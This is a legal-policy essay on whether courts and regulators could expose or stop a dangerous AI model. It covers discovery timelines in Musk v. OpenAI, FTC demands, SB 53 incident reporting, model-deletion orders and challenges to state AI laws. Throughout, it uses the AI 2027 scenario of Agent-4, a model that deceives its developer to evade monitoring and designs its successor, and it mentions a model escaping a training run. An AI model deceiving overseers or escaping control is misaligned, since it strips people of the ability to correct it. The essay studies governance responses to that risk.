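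Musk's case against OpenAI gives some idea of how long litigation takes to reveal internal decisions. His lawyers questioned Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, on October 1, 2025, almost 14 months after the federal complaint. Sutskever's lawyers had marked the session highly confidential, but *Ilya's 10-Hour Deposition in Musk v. OpenAI Lawsuit Reveals Explosive New Details* (Chelsea_Sun, 2025) described it publicly a month later. The journal of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took longer to become public. According to the news site Index.vn, Musk's side filed it under seal in October 2025 and it became public in January 2026. At trial there is almost no delay, because reporters hear the evidence when the jury does.

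Lawyers can move much faster when they know exactly what to ask for. During Sutskever's deposition, Musk's lawyer complained that Sutskever had not handed over a memo he had written about Brockman. Sutskever's lawyer replied that nobody had requested it. MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must turn over secretive 'Brockman memo,' US judge says* (2025) reported 17 days later that a magistrate judge had ordered Sutskever to produce the memo and sit for a second deposition. A judge can also allow expedited discovery before the usual starting date, most often to prepare for a preliminary injunction hearing.

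### What came out of Musk v. OpenAI

The table lists four disclosures that bear on who controls OpenAI or how it handles safety. The last column counts from August 5, 2024, when Musk filed his federal complaint. It is the better measure of how fast discovery works, because no court could have released anything before someone sued.

| Disclosure | Written or happened | Public | Total lag | Time since the complaint |
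|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brockman's journal on leaving the nonprofit structure | November 6, 2017 | January 2026 | 8 years 2 months | 17 months |
| Sutskever's memo on Sam Altman, with his sworn explanation | By mid-November 2023 | By November 2, 2025 | About 2 years | 15 months |
| Mira Murati's testimony about a safety review | By mid-November 2023 | May 6, 2026 | About 2.5 years | 21 months |
| Tasha McCauley's testimony about the board's distrust of Altman | By November 2023 | May 7, 2026 | About 2.5 years | 21 months |

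Parts of the last two may have become public earlier. Heath (2026) reports in *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* that partial depositions of both women were among thousands of pages unsealed that January.

While OpenAI's founders were arguing about its future, Brockman wrote in his journal that he did not want to tell Musk they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A B-corp is a for-profit company with a stated social purpose.) He also wrote that converting the nonprofit without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

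OpenAI answered by publishing longer extracts. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) argues that Brockman was explaining why he should not accept Musk's terms and later break them, and that he never accepted them. The notes of an earlier call also show Musk discussing a move to a for-profit structure. According to the company, Musk had demanded full control and talked about his children controlling human-level AI. The extracts make Brockman look better than Musk's filing did, but they still show that Brockman expected a "very nasty fight" over a change he wanted.

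Sutskever's 52-page memo concerned the board's dismissal of Altman in November 2023 and accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". In the *Videotaped Deposition of Ilya Sutskever*, he confirmed that he had written it at the independent directors' request and thought they should fire Altman. He had sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. The *Wall Street Journal* had already published an account of the firing in March 2025, so the deposition was valuable mainly because Sutskever had to answer questions about his evidence under oath.

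Some of that evidence turned out to be weak. One section of the memo accused Altman of lying to Murati, then the chief technology officer, about whether GPT-4 Turbo had to go through the company's safety board. Sutskever testified that he had heard this only from Murati. He did not know whether the model had gone through the board or whether Altman had opposed a review. A judge who had seen only the memo could easily have given it too much weight.

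Murati testified that Altman had incorrectly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. Musk's lawyers asked David Schizer, an expert on nonprofits, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a review and misled others about it. Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model proved safe, Piedmont Exedra reported. The jury did not have to decide whether the assumption was true.

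McCauley, a former director, testified that the board "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Another former director, Helen Toner, cited Altman's "resistance of board oversight" (Fortune, 2026). Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, described the closure of two teams that studied long-term risks, but the press had already covered both closures in 2024.

These witnesses described people who were supposed to supervise the company but could not rely on what its chief executive told them. None of them described a model with hidden goals, or a test result that showed one, but their testimony is still relevant to a takeover scenario because the safety committee in OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California and Delaware also depends on the company for its information.

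### Demands that need no lawsuit

State attorneys general can issue investigative subpoenas before they decide whether to sue, so they do not have to wait for discovery. If a company refuses to comply, the state asks a judge to enforce the subpoena. California used a subpoena to question OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack much sooner than a lawsuit would have allowed, but the state says it got few useful answers.

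The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection law, can use a similar tool, the civil investigative demand. It sent one to OpenAI and one to Anthropic on October 14, 2026. Each was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). Twelve days later the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives (Curi 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The plaintiff in Musk's case waited more than a year for comparable testimony.

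The FTC opened its investigation in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), but did not send its document demands until 85 days after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack. A company can then ask the agency to withdraw or narrow a demand, and if it still refuses to comply, the FTC has to go to court.

California's SB 53, a frontier AI law that the governor signed in September 2025, requires companies to report certain incidents without being asked. As enacted, it gives frontier developers 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's emergency services office. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

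One type of reportable incident closely resembles the central event of *AI 2027*. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenBrain's evidence against Agent-4 might qualify, but its leaders think the evidence is circumstantial, so they could tell themselves that no report is due yet. The law's separate category for loss of control applies only if someone dies or is injured, which would exclude an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

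SB 53 also forbids developers from retaliating against certain employees who warn the state attorney general or federal authorities about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage such risks, so the alignment team would probably qualify, but an engineer elsewhere in the company might not. State law also could not authorize OpenBrain's staff to disclose classified information.

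| Tool | Who starts it | Speed | Who sees the result first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | A party to a lawsuit | 15 to 21 months from complaint to publication in Musk's case | The other side's lawyers |
| State subpoena | An attorney general | 72 days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack | The attorney general's office |
| FTC demand | The FTC | 85 days after the same disclosure; demands for testimony 12 days later | The FTC |
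| SB 53 incident report | The developer | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours in an emergency | California's emergency services office or another authority |
| Whistleblower's report | An employee | Possibly the same day | A regulator or senior manager |

The two fastest tools depend on someone inside the company deciding to speak. Under SB 53, a developer that stays silent faces a fine of at most $1 million per violation, about 0.0001 percent of OpenAI's $852 billion valuation in May 2026. The law also exempts incident reports from public records requests, so a nonprofit considering a lawsuit would not see them.

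A federal reporting rule may now reveal incidents faster than litigation does. In October 2026 the Trump administration's AI task force announced that all AI companies must notify it of incidents immediately, Curi reported. The rule would help less in a story like *AI 2027*, where the White House already knows about the evidence and has a seat on the committee that votes to keep using the model.

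### The price of opening the files

The prospect of discovery gives executives a reason to stop writing things down. Sutskever's disappearing email is one example, though he was hiding it from Altman and the press rather than from a court. OpenAI (2026) made a more serious accusation against Musk's company, xAI, in a separate antitrust case in Texas. It submitted a sworn statement by xAI's former chief financial officer that senior leaders discussed business almost entirely over Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically. Allegedly, Musk set his messages to delete within a week, and executives used shorter settings for more sensitive subjects. The witness now works for OpenAI, so his account calls for some caution.

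A company must preserve relevant records once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. If it destroys messages to keep them from the other side, a federal judge can tell the jury to presume they were unfavorable to the company, but an executive might still prefer that to letting the jury read them.

OpenBrain could avoid a written record of its meetings by holding them over the phone, but its researchers could not study Agent-4 without storing test results and readings of the model's internal activity. A plaintiff would therefore probably have more success proving what the tests found than what the chief executive thought of them.

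Rivals can use discovery to look for trade secrets. In the same Texas case, which concerns ChatGPT's place on the iPhone, xAI requested OpenAI's source code. The US District Court for the Northern District of Texas denied the request in its *Order* (2026) because the code was not relevant to whether Apple had unlawfully excluded xAI's chatbot. The judge added that a party seeking such sensitive material must first try to get the information another way. This requirement is a sensible protection against speculative requests, but it would also slow down a safety group that wanted its experts to inspect a model. The group would do better to ask first for the developer's own test results.

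A lawsuit can reduce the privacy of users who aren't party to it. The *New York Times* and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and in May 2025 a magistrate judge ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted within 30 days. The order covered most individual users but not business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise. It ended on September 26 under a deal between the two sides. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the company still holds some of the data.

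The publishers later won access to 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. On November 7, 2025, the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce them; she refused to reconsider on December 2, and a district judge upheld the order on January 5, 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) and the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. OpenAI's objections to the first ruling took 59 days to resolve.

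Preserving records is the part of litigation that could help most in an AI emergency. It costs a developer much less than stopping a training run, and a judge can order it without deciding who is right. A plaintiff worried about a model like Agent-4 could ask on the first day for an order to save its activity logs, test results and earlier versions. Investigators could then examine them if the court later granted access.

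Companies can also use discovery against their critics. During Musk's suit, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had opposed its restructuring or campaigned for AI regulation. One was Encode, which supported SB 53 and had filed a brief backing Musk's request for an injunction. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said in October 2025 that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a demand for private messages, including some with legislators and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that the company wanted to know who was funding the groups and whether they were working with Musk.

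OpenAI could fairly ask whether Musk was paying for a brief from an organization that had taken a side in the case. But private messages with legislators about a bill have little to do with that question, and a small nonprofit may have to spend a large part of its budget on lawyers just to object. Employees who want to warn someone outside an AI developer are most likely to contact people at groups like these, and fewer will write if they think OpenAI can obtain their messages.

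### Could a concealed finding come out in time?

If a lawsuit against OpenBrain moved at the pace of Musk's case, a plaintiff who sued on October 8, 2027, a week after the leak in the earlier example, would not make the first internal documents public until January 2029. That would be about a year after the point of no return.

A narrow request could be faster. Suppose the judge allowed expedited discovery and ordered OpenBrain to produce the test results mentioned in the leaked memo, acting as quickly as the court in Musk's case did over the missing memo. The order would come on October 25. That might be too late for the committee's vote but would leave about two months before the point of no return. This estimate is optimistic because Musk's case had been running for more than a year and already had a magistrate judge handling such disputes. The request also depends entirely on the leak,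 since without it nobody outside OpenBrain would know to ask for the results.

Discovery's main effect is probably to deter people from hiding evidence. An executive who buried a warning about Agent-4 would most likely believe that the warning was wrong and that the company would still be in business two years later, and so should expect to be questioned under oath about the decision, with the written warning in evidence. The threat is therefore strongest against people who doubt the danger, who are also the most tempted to conceal the evidence. It would not deter someone who expected to have enough power by then to ignore a court.

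## Can a court order a trained model to be deleted?

Algorithmic disgorgement is an order to delete a trained model or algorithm because a company built it from unlawfully obtained data. It is named after disgorgement, an older remedy that makes wrongdoers give up their profits. The FTC has obtained such orders since 2019, mostly through settlements and against specialized software such as face recognition. No American court is known to have ordered a company to destroy a large language model.

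### The Federal Trade Commission's orders

In September 2019 the FTC fined Google for collecting children's data on YouTube without their parents' consent, but let it keep the algorithm it had trained on that data. Commissioner Rohit Chopra dissented partly for that reason. Two months later the agency ordered the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to delete its algorithms as well as its data. Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter later explained that when companies collect data illegally, they should not profit from "any algorithm developed using it", as quoted in Mintz's *Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2024).

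| Company and year | What the FTC alleged | What the company had to delete | Deadline | How the case ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | It told Facebook users that its app did not collect identifying information | The data, and any algorithms that came from it even in part | 10 days after the order took effect | The company did not respond |
| Everalbum, 2021 | Its photo app turned on face recognition without asking most users, and kept photos from closed accounts | Those photos, and models built from users' photos | 90 days for the models | Settlement |
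| WW (formerly Weight Watchers) and its app Kurbo, 2022 | They collected children's data without proper parental consent | The data, and models built from it even in part | 90 days for the models | Settlement |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | Its stores' face recognition wrongly flagged customers as likely criminals | Customers' photos and videos, and models derived from them | 45 days for the photos and videos | Settlement |

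Cambridge Analytica was bankrupt and neither answered the FTC's complaint nor opposed its motion for a decision, according to Phillips in *Opinion of the Commission*. Even so, the process was slow. The FTC filed the complaint on July 24, 2019, and issued its order on November 25. The *Final Order* took effect 60 days after service and gave the company 10 more days to delete everything. The deadline therefore fell at least 194 days after the complaint, which is longer than the whole crisis in the race ending of *AI 2027*.

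By 2022 the deletion clause was becoming routine. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) noted that the FTC had included the clause in its WW settlement even though algorithms were not the real issue.

Rite Aid's case is closer to one about a dangerous model, because the FTC objected to what the system did to customers. Christina Lee's *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* treats the case as an expansion of the remedy, and distinguishes deleting a model because of how a company got its data from deleting it because of how the company used it. According to the FTC, the order also required Rite Aid to tell third parties to delete their copies. But the order identified the models by the photos they were built from, so it is only a partial precedent for deleting a model because of its behavior.

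*The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) lists similar orders against the camera maker Ring and the education company Edmodo in 2023, the software company Avast and the data broker X-Mode in 2024, and the data brokers Mobilewalla and Gravy Analytics in January 2025. Ring could keep a model if deleting it was technically infeasible. The FTC has also chosen not to use the remedy in some cases. When it accused Amazon in 2023 of unlawfully keeping children's voice recordings from its Alexa devices, it restricted future training but let the company keep its existing models.

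Because these companies settled or did not respond, no court has decided whether the FTC can demand deletion over a company's objection. Wilf-Townsend thinks the agency could rely on its statutory power to seek permanent injunctions. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that this power does not let the FTC recover money, but the ruling did not restrict forward-looking orders.

The agency's position in 2026 is unclear. In December 2025 it withdrew an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing service, saying it unduly burdened AI innovation. Ten months later it demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about their security incidents. It has not announced a deletion order against either company, and its willingness to investigate them is weak evidence that it would seek one.

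### Copyright, privacy and state law

The US Copyright Act has the most explicit rule on destruction. Under section 503(b), a court can order the destruction of infringing copies and of the articles used to make them, which originally meant things like printing plates. If a language model can reproduce a newspaper story nearly word for word, a plaintiff can argue that the model is one of those articles. The judge can refuse to order destruction, and would first apply a test much like the one for a preliminary injunction.

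In its 2023 suit against OpenAI, the *New York Times* asked the court to order the destruction of every GPT model, other language model and training set containing its articles, according to Wilf-Townsend. In early 2024 the law professor Pamela Samuelson found such a request in four of 16 copyright complaints over generative AI.

Under section 503(b), a court can order destruction only "as part of a final judgment or decree" (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Deletion Is Not Infringement*, 2025). However, the same statute lets a judge impound infringing articles while a case is pending. A judge who accepted that a model was such an article could in principle take it out of use much earlier, without destroying it.

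The plaintiff must also show infringement, and American courts have not settled when training infringes. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic could train its models on legally acquired books but had infringed copyright by downloading and keeping pirated ones. In 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against a defunct legal research startup that had copied a competitor's material, but said the case was not about generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

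Anthropic settled with the authors for $1.5 billion. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), citing Courthouse News Service, reported that the company must destroy its original copies of the pirated works within 30 days of final judgment. The settlement did not require it to destroy its models, probably because Alsup had ruled for the authors on the pirated library but against them on training. The Tech Law Forum points out that the remedy covers stored datasets but does not address what a model has already absorbed from them.

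Music publishers also failed to get a preliminary injunction against Anthropic. Judge Eumi Lee denied their request on March 25, 2025, partly because the injunction's scope was too vague. *Injunctive Relief Is Not Yet a Viable Remedy for Copyright Infringement Claims* (Li, 2025) argues that the obstacle was the lack of clear, manageable terms rather than technical difficulty. The case was about the use of song lyrics, not deleting Claude, but a request to delete "everything derived from" a dataset would face the same objection.

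A German court has come closer to ordering deletion. On July 31, 2026, a regional court in Munich ruled for GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, and against the American music generator Suno. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* (2026) reports that the judges ordered Suno to stop storing six songs as parameters inside its model and to stop offering that model in Germany. The 250,000 euro penalty applies to each breach.

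Read literally, the storage order requires Suno to remove the songs from the weights or stop storing the model. But Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026) explains that the infringement lay in models hosted on German servers, so Suno might be able to comply by moving the model abroad and blocking German customers. The court also forbade Suno to copy the six songs for training in the United States, however.

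The same Munich court had ruled against OpenAI in November 2025, holding that song lyrics were embodied in its models' parameters "even if only as probability values", as The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* puts it. A week earlier, a High Court judge in London had held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because it did not store the photographs used to train it. A judge who thinks a model contains no copies has less reason to order its deletion.

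Privacy regulators may also be able to require deletion. The UK's regulator wrote in 2020 that erasing someone's data might require a company to retrain a model or delete it, according to *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021). The board that coordinates the European Union's regulators said in December 2024 that those regulators could order the erasure of an unlawfully trained model if milder measures would not work. In practice, European regulators have relied more on fines and temporary bans, such as Italy's block on ChatGPT in 2023, which lasted about four weeks.

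State attorneys general can also ask for deletion. Texas did so when it sued Meta over its use of face recognition, a case Meta settled for $1.4 billion in 2024. PPC Land (2026) reported that Florida's complaint against OpenAI asks for "disgorgement". On its own, that word normally means giving up profits, so a state that wants a model deleted would have to ask for deletion explicitly.

### Why data is hard to remove from a model

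A large model may contain hundreds of billions of weights. During training, each document slightly changes many of them, and later documents change the same ones again. An engineer therefore can't find the part that came from one book and cut it out. But the model can still reproduce some of the text it was trained on. Wilf-Townsend describes an experiment in which Google researchers extracted more than 10,000 memorized passages from ChatGPT.

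A company that has to remove data but wants to keep a working product has three main options:

| Method | What the company does | What may remain | Effect on a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | Trains a new model without the disputed data | Nothing from that data, if the company finds every copy | The danger may return if it came from the training method |
| Machine unlearning | Adjusts the existing model so that it behaves as if it had never seen the data | Traces that the tests miss | Might remove some hazardous knowledge, but there may be no data to blame for a hidden goal |
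| Output filter | Blocks certain answers before users see them | The entire model | Restricts users, but not someone who holds the weights |

Full retraining is the most reliable way to remove data and also the most expensive. Wilf-Townsend cites estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Both models are old by 2026 standards, and retraining a newer one could cost much more. *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) notes that retraining becomes infeasible as models grow or deletion requests become more frequent.

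That paper proposes a cheaper method. It predicts how a model trained without the disputed data would respond to various inputs, then gives the existing model some extra training, called fine-tuning, to make it respond the same way. The method worked well in the paper's experiments, but they show only that the fine-tuned model behaves like one trained without the data on the inputs tested, not that the data has no remaining influence. Some other methods offer mathematical guarantees, but they usually require a company to plan for deletion before it starts training.

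*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) says that unlearning could in principle be a more precise alternative to deleting a whole model, but that a court or regulator would still have to ask whether a particular method suits the target, what it costs and how well it works. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists unlearning and model disgorgement among the field's unsolved problems.

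Filters are much easier to install. In the music publishers' case, Anthropic agreed to keep the safeguards that stop Claude from reproducing lyrics. Such filters may be enough when the harm comes from customers reading copied text. But a filter leaves the weights unchanged, so it would offer little protection if someone stole them.

Deleting the entire model avoids these problems, because nobody has to work out which weights came from which data. A judge would only need to know which files to destroy, and the main difficulty would be finding all of them.

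### Copies, successors and proof

A model's weights are ordinary computer files. A model with 500 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A developer will have backups, checkpoints saved during training, and copies on the servers that run the model for customers. Cloud companies and other partners may hold more copies. An order that named only the finished model could fail to cover a checkpoint saved the day before.

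The company may also have used the model to make others. It can fine-tune a copy, or use distillation, training a second model on the first one's outputs. The distilled model has different weights and may never have been trained on the original data. The FTC's wording in the Everalbum case, which covered models developed "in whole or in part using" the data, arguably includes a distilled model. A company could reply that it used only the first model's outputs, and no court has settled the point.

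In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5. An order to delete Agent-4 would therefore achieve little unless it also covered any model that Agent-4 had helped train or design. By late 2026, developers use their models so widely in research that this wording could cover almost everything a company builds next. A judge would probably want a narrower definition, such as models trained on Agent-4's outputs or with code it wrote.

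The FTC has mostly relied on companies to confirm their own compliance. Cambridge Analytica had 10 days after the order took effect to send a sworn list of everyone with whom it had shared the data, and 30 days to send a sworn statement confirming the deletion. WW had to swear that it had deleted its models, according to *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022). Everalbum, by then called Paravision, reported in January 2022 that it had done the same. Mintz concludes that FTC orders have led to the destruction of algorithms, but the Everalbum example depends on the company's word.

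There is good reason to want more than a certification of deletion. After news reports in December 2015, Facebook demanded that the people behind the Cambridge Analytica project delete its users' data. The app's developer and an affiliated company certified that they had. According to Phillips, other people or entities still had the data, or models based on it, when the FTC decided the case almost four years later.

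A court could appoint an independent expert to inspect the developer's storage systems, compare them with its backup and download logs, and question the engineers under oath. The expert could search for exact copies by computing a digital fingerprint of each file, but this would miss any copy in which even one weight had been changed. Searching the company's servers also can't rule out a copy on a drive kept elsewhere.

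Unlearning is harder still to verify, because the model remains and only its contents are supposed to have changed. *Verification of Machine Unlearning Is Fragile* (2024) showed how a dishonest company could pass the existing checks while keeping what it had promised to remove. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026), a paper on auditing companies' compliance, cites that work.

Litigants can spend years arguing even over what a model was trained on. In July 2026 the *New York Times* and other newspapers asked a judge to penalize OpenAI, alleging that it had misrepresented its ability to search its training data and had deleted evidence, Copyhype (2026) reported. If the two sides cannot agree on what is in the training data, a judge will find it hard to decide which models an order based on that data covers.

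### Deletion as a response to a dangerous model

Deletion has an advantage over most of the orders that plaintiffs have sought from AI companies, because a company that deletes every copy of a model can't keep using it internally. OpenBrain could obey an order about advertising or public releases and still use Agent-4 for research.

The main legal difficulty is that existing orders respond to unlawful data, but a model can be dangerous even if its developer obtained every document legally. A plaintiff could use a data claim as a pretext. Frontier models train on so much text that somebody probably has a complaint about some of it, and under the FTC's usual wording even a tiny share of unlawful data would be enough to require deletion. Wilf-Townsend calls this a "no bad bytes" rule and illustrates it with Shakespeare, whose complete works would make up about 0.000009 percent of GPT-4's reported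 training data. If using them had been unlawful, the rule would require OpenAI to destroy the whole model.

Wilf-Townsend argues that this is grossly disproportionate and would let plaintiffs turn small claims into threats to a company's survival. He wants judges to consider how culpable the company was, what each side and the public would lose, and whether a narrower remedy would work. Supporters of the rule answer that rich companies can treat fines as a business expense, so only a severe penalty will deter them. But Wilf-Townsend's approach is close to how judges already decide whether to grant injunctions, so a plaintiff with a minor data claim should expect money or an order to delete the data. The judge might never hear evidence about the model's behavior, much as the judge in Musk's case kept the danger of AI out of a trial about a charity.

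Public nuisance law might suit a dangerous model better, since its usual remedy, abatement, targets the danger. A state would have to prove that the model itself was the danger and that better containment would not be enough, but it would not have to find any unlawful data. No court is known to have ordered a model deleted on this theory.

A deletion order would also probably come too late. Destroying the only copies of a model cannot be undone, so a judge would be very reluctant to order it before a full trial, and by then the developer might have replaced the model several times. An order to delete an unfinished model would be somewhat easier to get, because the developer would lose less. OpenAI abandoned a training run in September 2026 after the model escaped, which suggests that a developer can bear such a loss.

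Deletion might not remove the danger for long, either. A developer that kept its code, data and staff could train a similar model again, and if nobody understood why the first one had become deceptive, the second might become deceptive too. The order would need to restrict how the company trained the replacement, which would raise the same problems as Florida's request for "independent safety guardrails".

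Immediate deletion could also harm safety by destroying a model that researchers need to study. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the researchers who expose Agent-4 need copies of it to question. If a judge had ordered OpenBrain to delete the model as soon as the memo leaked, the researchers would have had no copies. A deletion order can also conflict with a duty to preserve evidence, which is why the Cambridge Analytica order allowed the company to keep material that a government agency or another court needed.

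Quarantine would avoid some of these problems. A judge could order the developer to shut down every running copy, stop using the model to train others, and place one encrypted copy with a neutral expert who could test it offline. The developer could get the model back if it won the case, so a judge might order this within weeks, in a preliminary injunction. The expert's copy would need strong protection against theft.

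Neither quarantine nor deletion would work if someone outside the court's reach already had the weights. In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies steal Agent-2 in February 2027. If an American judge then ordered OpenBrain to delete Agent-2, the Chinese copy would keep running.

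## When do courts block AI regulation instead of AI development?

AI developers can ask for injunctions too, usually against the states that regulate them. By mid-November 2026, none of the suits against OpenAI and its rivals had led to an order to stop training a model. Over the previous few years, however, federal judges had suspended several state laws on AI and social media, some before they took effect. A state attorney general who wants to enforce a new AI safety law may therefore have to defend the law in court first.

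### Seven state laws

The table lists seven state laws that companies, trade associations or users have challenged in federal court, along with the number of days from the filing of each suit to the first ruling on a preliminary injunction.

| Law | Enacted | Suit filed | First ruling | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: design of online services for children | September 15, 2022 | December 14, 2022 | Granted September 18, 2023 (278 days) | Appeals court kept only part of the injunction in August 2024; trial judge blocked the whole law again in March 2025, and California appealed |
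| California: election deepfakes | September 17, 2024 | September 17, 2024 | Mostly granted October 2, 2024 (15 days) | Same judge struck the law down in August 2025 |
| Florida: children's social media accounts | March 25, 2024 | October 28, 2024 | Granted June 3, 2025 (218 days) | Appeals court suspended the injunction on November 25, 2025 |
| Texas: age checks in app stores | May 27, 2025 | October 16, 2025 | Granted December 23, 2025 (68 days) | Appeals court suspended the injunction on June 4, 2026 |
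| California: disclosure of AI training data | September 28, 2024 | December 29, 2025 | Denied March 4, 2026 (65 days) | xAI appealed; briefing continued in July 2026 |
| Colorado: AI Act | May 17, 2024 | April 9, 2026 | Enforcement paused by agreement April 27, 2026 (18 days) | Legislature replaced the law in May 2026 |
| Minnesota: AI-generated fake nudes | May 7, 2026 | July 27, 2026 | Denied September 4, 2026 (39 days) | Appeals court blocked the law on October 2, 2026 |

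The plaintiffs in all seven cases relied at least partly on the First Amendment, which stops governments from restricting speech without a strong enough reason. The fastest contested ruling came in *Kohls v. Bonta*. Christopher Kohls had posted a parody video with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, and he sued on the day California's governor signed the deepfake law. The statute was short, and the presidential election seven weeks later gave the judge a deadline.

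Florida and Texas lost at first but won on appeal. *Texas App Store Injunction Remains Blocked, Fifth Circuit Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) quotes the appeals judges as finding the balance of equities and the public interest "clearcut in Texas's favor". In August, *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (Davila, 2026) refused Meta and TikTok injunctions against California's attorney general.

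Elon Musk's company xAI brought or joined the last three cases in the table, suing three states in seven months. California's law requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of the data they used to train their models. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes at length from the ruling on xAI's challenge to that law, in which Judge Jesus Bernal found that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning but not a likelihood. Safety plaintiffs face the same difficulty, because a possibility of harm is not enough under the *Winter* test.

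xAI at first failed to block Minnesota's ban on tools that create realistic nude images of identifiable people because it had waited too long to act. It sued 81 days after the ban was enacted and asked for a temporary restraining order two days later. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota refused the order on July 31. In September the judge wrote that if xAI "genuinely feared irreparable harm", it would have acted sooner, as quoted in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). Four weeks later the federal appeals court in St. Louis put the law on hold, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

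The same appeals court had been stricter about delay in February. It left Minnesota's law against election deepfakes in force because a state legislator had waited 16 months to request an injunction, Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reported. A company can evidently wait three months and still win, but waiting is risky.

The case over Colorado's AI Act never reached a contested ruling. The act would have required companies to assess and reduce the risk that AI systems discriminate in areas such as hiring and lending. The state's attorney general agreed not to enforce the act until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction. The order, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), also barred new investigations under the act and applied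 to any replacement law from the same legislative session.

Seventeen days later the governor signed a much narrower law, which dropped the required risk assessments and is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The suit probably contributed, but it was not the only cause. The governor had criticized the original law when signing it in 2024, and McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* (2026) traces the new version to a working group the governor convened the previous fall.

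### Could the same arguments defeat a frontier-safety law?

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and information about how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties, according to *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026). Neither law regulates what a model may say, so a free speech challenge would focus on what the companies themselves have to write.

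American appeals courts have treated computer code as speech since about 2000, because programmers use it to communicate ideas. But a government can regulate what code does more easily than what it expresses. A federal appeals court in New York drew this distinction in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a case about a program for copying DVDs. A rule requiring containment tests before a training run would mostly concern what the code does. A developer could reply that training creates a system for producing speech, but this free speech claim would be weaker than one against a ban on publishing a program.

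Whether a model's output counts as speech is less settled. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a suit over a teenager's death, to hold that a chatbot's words were protected speech. This question matters more for Minnesota's ban on fake nudes, or for Florida's request that ChatGPT stop using "I", than for SB 53.

Required reports are the greater legal weakness. Judges use three standards to review them, and Sokhansanj and Arnold explain that the choice often decides the case:

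| Standard | When a judge may use it | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The law dictates what a speaker says outside commercial speech | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest; laws rarely survive |
| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech, such as information about a product | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary |
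| *Zauderer* | Required commercial statements that are factual and uncontroversial | A reasonable connection to a substantial interest, without an undue burden; most laws survive |

Bernal applied intermediate scrutiny to California's training-data law because the summaries help customers compare AI products. In the children's design case, the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a requirement that companies report on their services' risks to children, because the judges thought it made businesses give opinions about harmful content. The requirement failed even though California had promised to keep the reports confidential.

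SB 53 falls somewhere between the two. A developer that publishes its assessment of catastrophic risk must make a judgment, as the companies in the design case did. However, California can point out that each developer writes its own safety framework, and that the disclosures concern a product's dangers, such as helping with biological weapons, rather than lawful posts that a child might read. Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that judges may be more cautious about disclosures that make a company's product look harmful, but they conclude that AI transparency laws "are not doomed".

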